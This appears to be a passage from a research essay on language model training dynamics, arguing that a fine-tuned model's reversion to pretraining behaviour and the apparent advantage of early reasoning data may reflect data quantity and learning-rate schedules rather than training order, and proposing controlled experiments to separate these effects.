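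A difference in the amount of data could produce much of a fine-tuned model's tendency to revert to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that a million pretraining examples favour the value 0 for some weight and a thousand fine-tuning examples favour 1. The value that fits all of them best is about 0.001. Training only on the fine-tuning examples moves the weight to 1, and then training on the full mixture moves it to about 0.001. The model reverts almost completely, but in this example the final value is the same whichever dataset came first.

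A model may drift back to its old behaviour through ordinary learning if the further training resembles the pretraining data or rewards that behaviour. Drift during training on unrelated material would be better evidence that the old behaviour had survived fine-tuning. Researchers could also reverse the sizes of the two stages, training the model on a small dataset first and a large one second. If the model then drifted towards what it learned from the second, the amount of data would explain the result better than the order.

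The amount of data explains how reversion changes with pretraining data more easily than how it changes with model size. Larger models may revert more because they keep more of what they learned in pretraining, as in the experiments that found less forgetting in larger pretrained models. If so, early features could persist more as models grow, even while differences between seeds shrink. Neither of these trends measures path-dependence as a whole.

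### Early reasoning data

Developers who want a model to reason well can include worked solutions in pretraining, save them for fine-tuning, or do both. Akter and others (2025) compared these choices in *Front-Loading Reasoning* and reported that reasoning data in pretraining brought benefits that later fine-tuning could not fully reproduce, even with more fine-tuning data.

One can conclude that this is a critical period, as it appears to be, only if the amounts of data match. Pretraining can include billions of tokens of reasoning data, whereas fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller, so doubling a fine-tuning set may still leave the model with far less reasoning data in total. The experiment by Sam and colleagues had the same problem, because introducing safety data earlier also meant using more of it.

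A stricter test would place one fixed collection of reasoning text at the beginning, middle or end of training, keeping the rest of the training text the same. The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so a token near the end changes the weights less than the same token near the beginning. Reasoning text might therefore seem to work better early only because the learning rate was higher. Repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate would separate this effect from any lasting advantage of learning to reason first.
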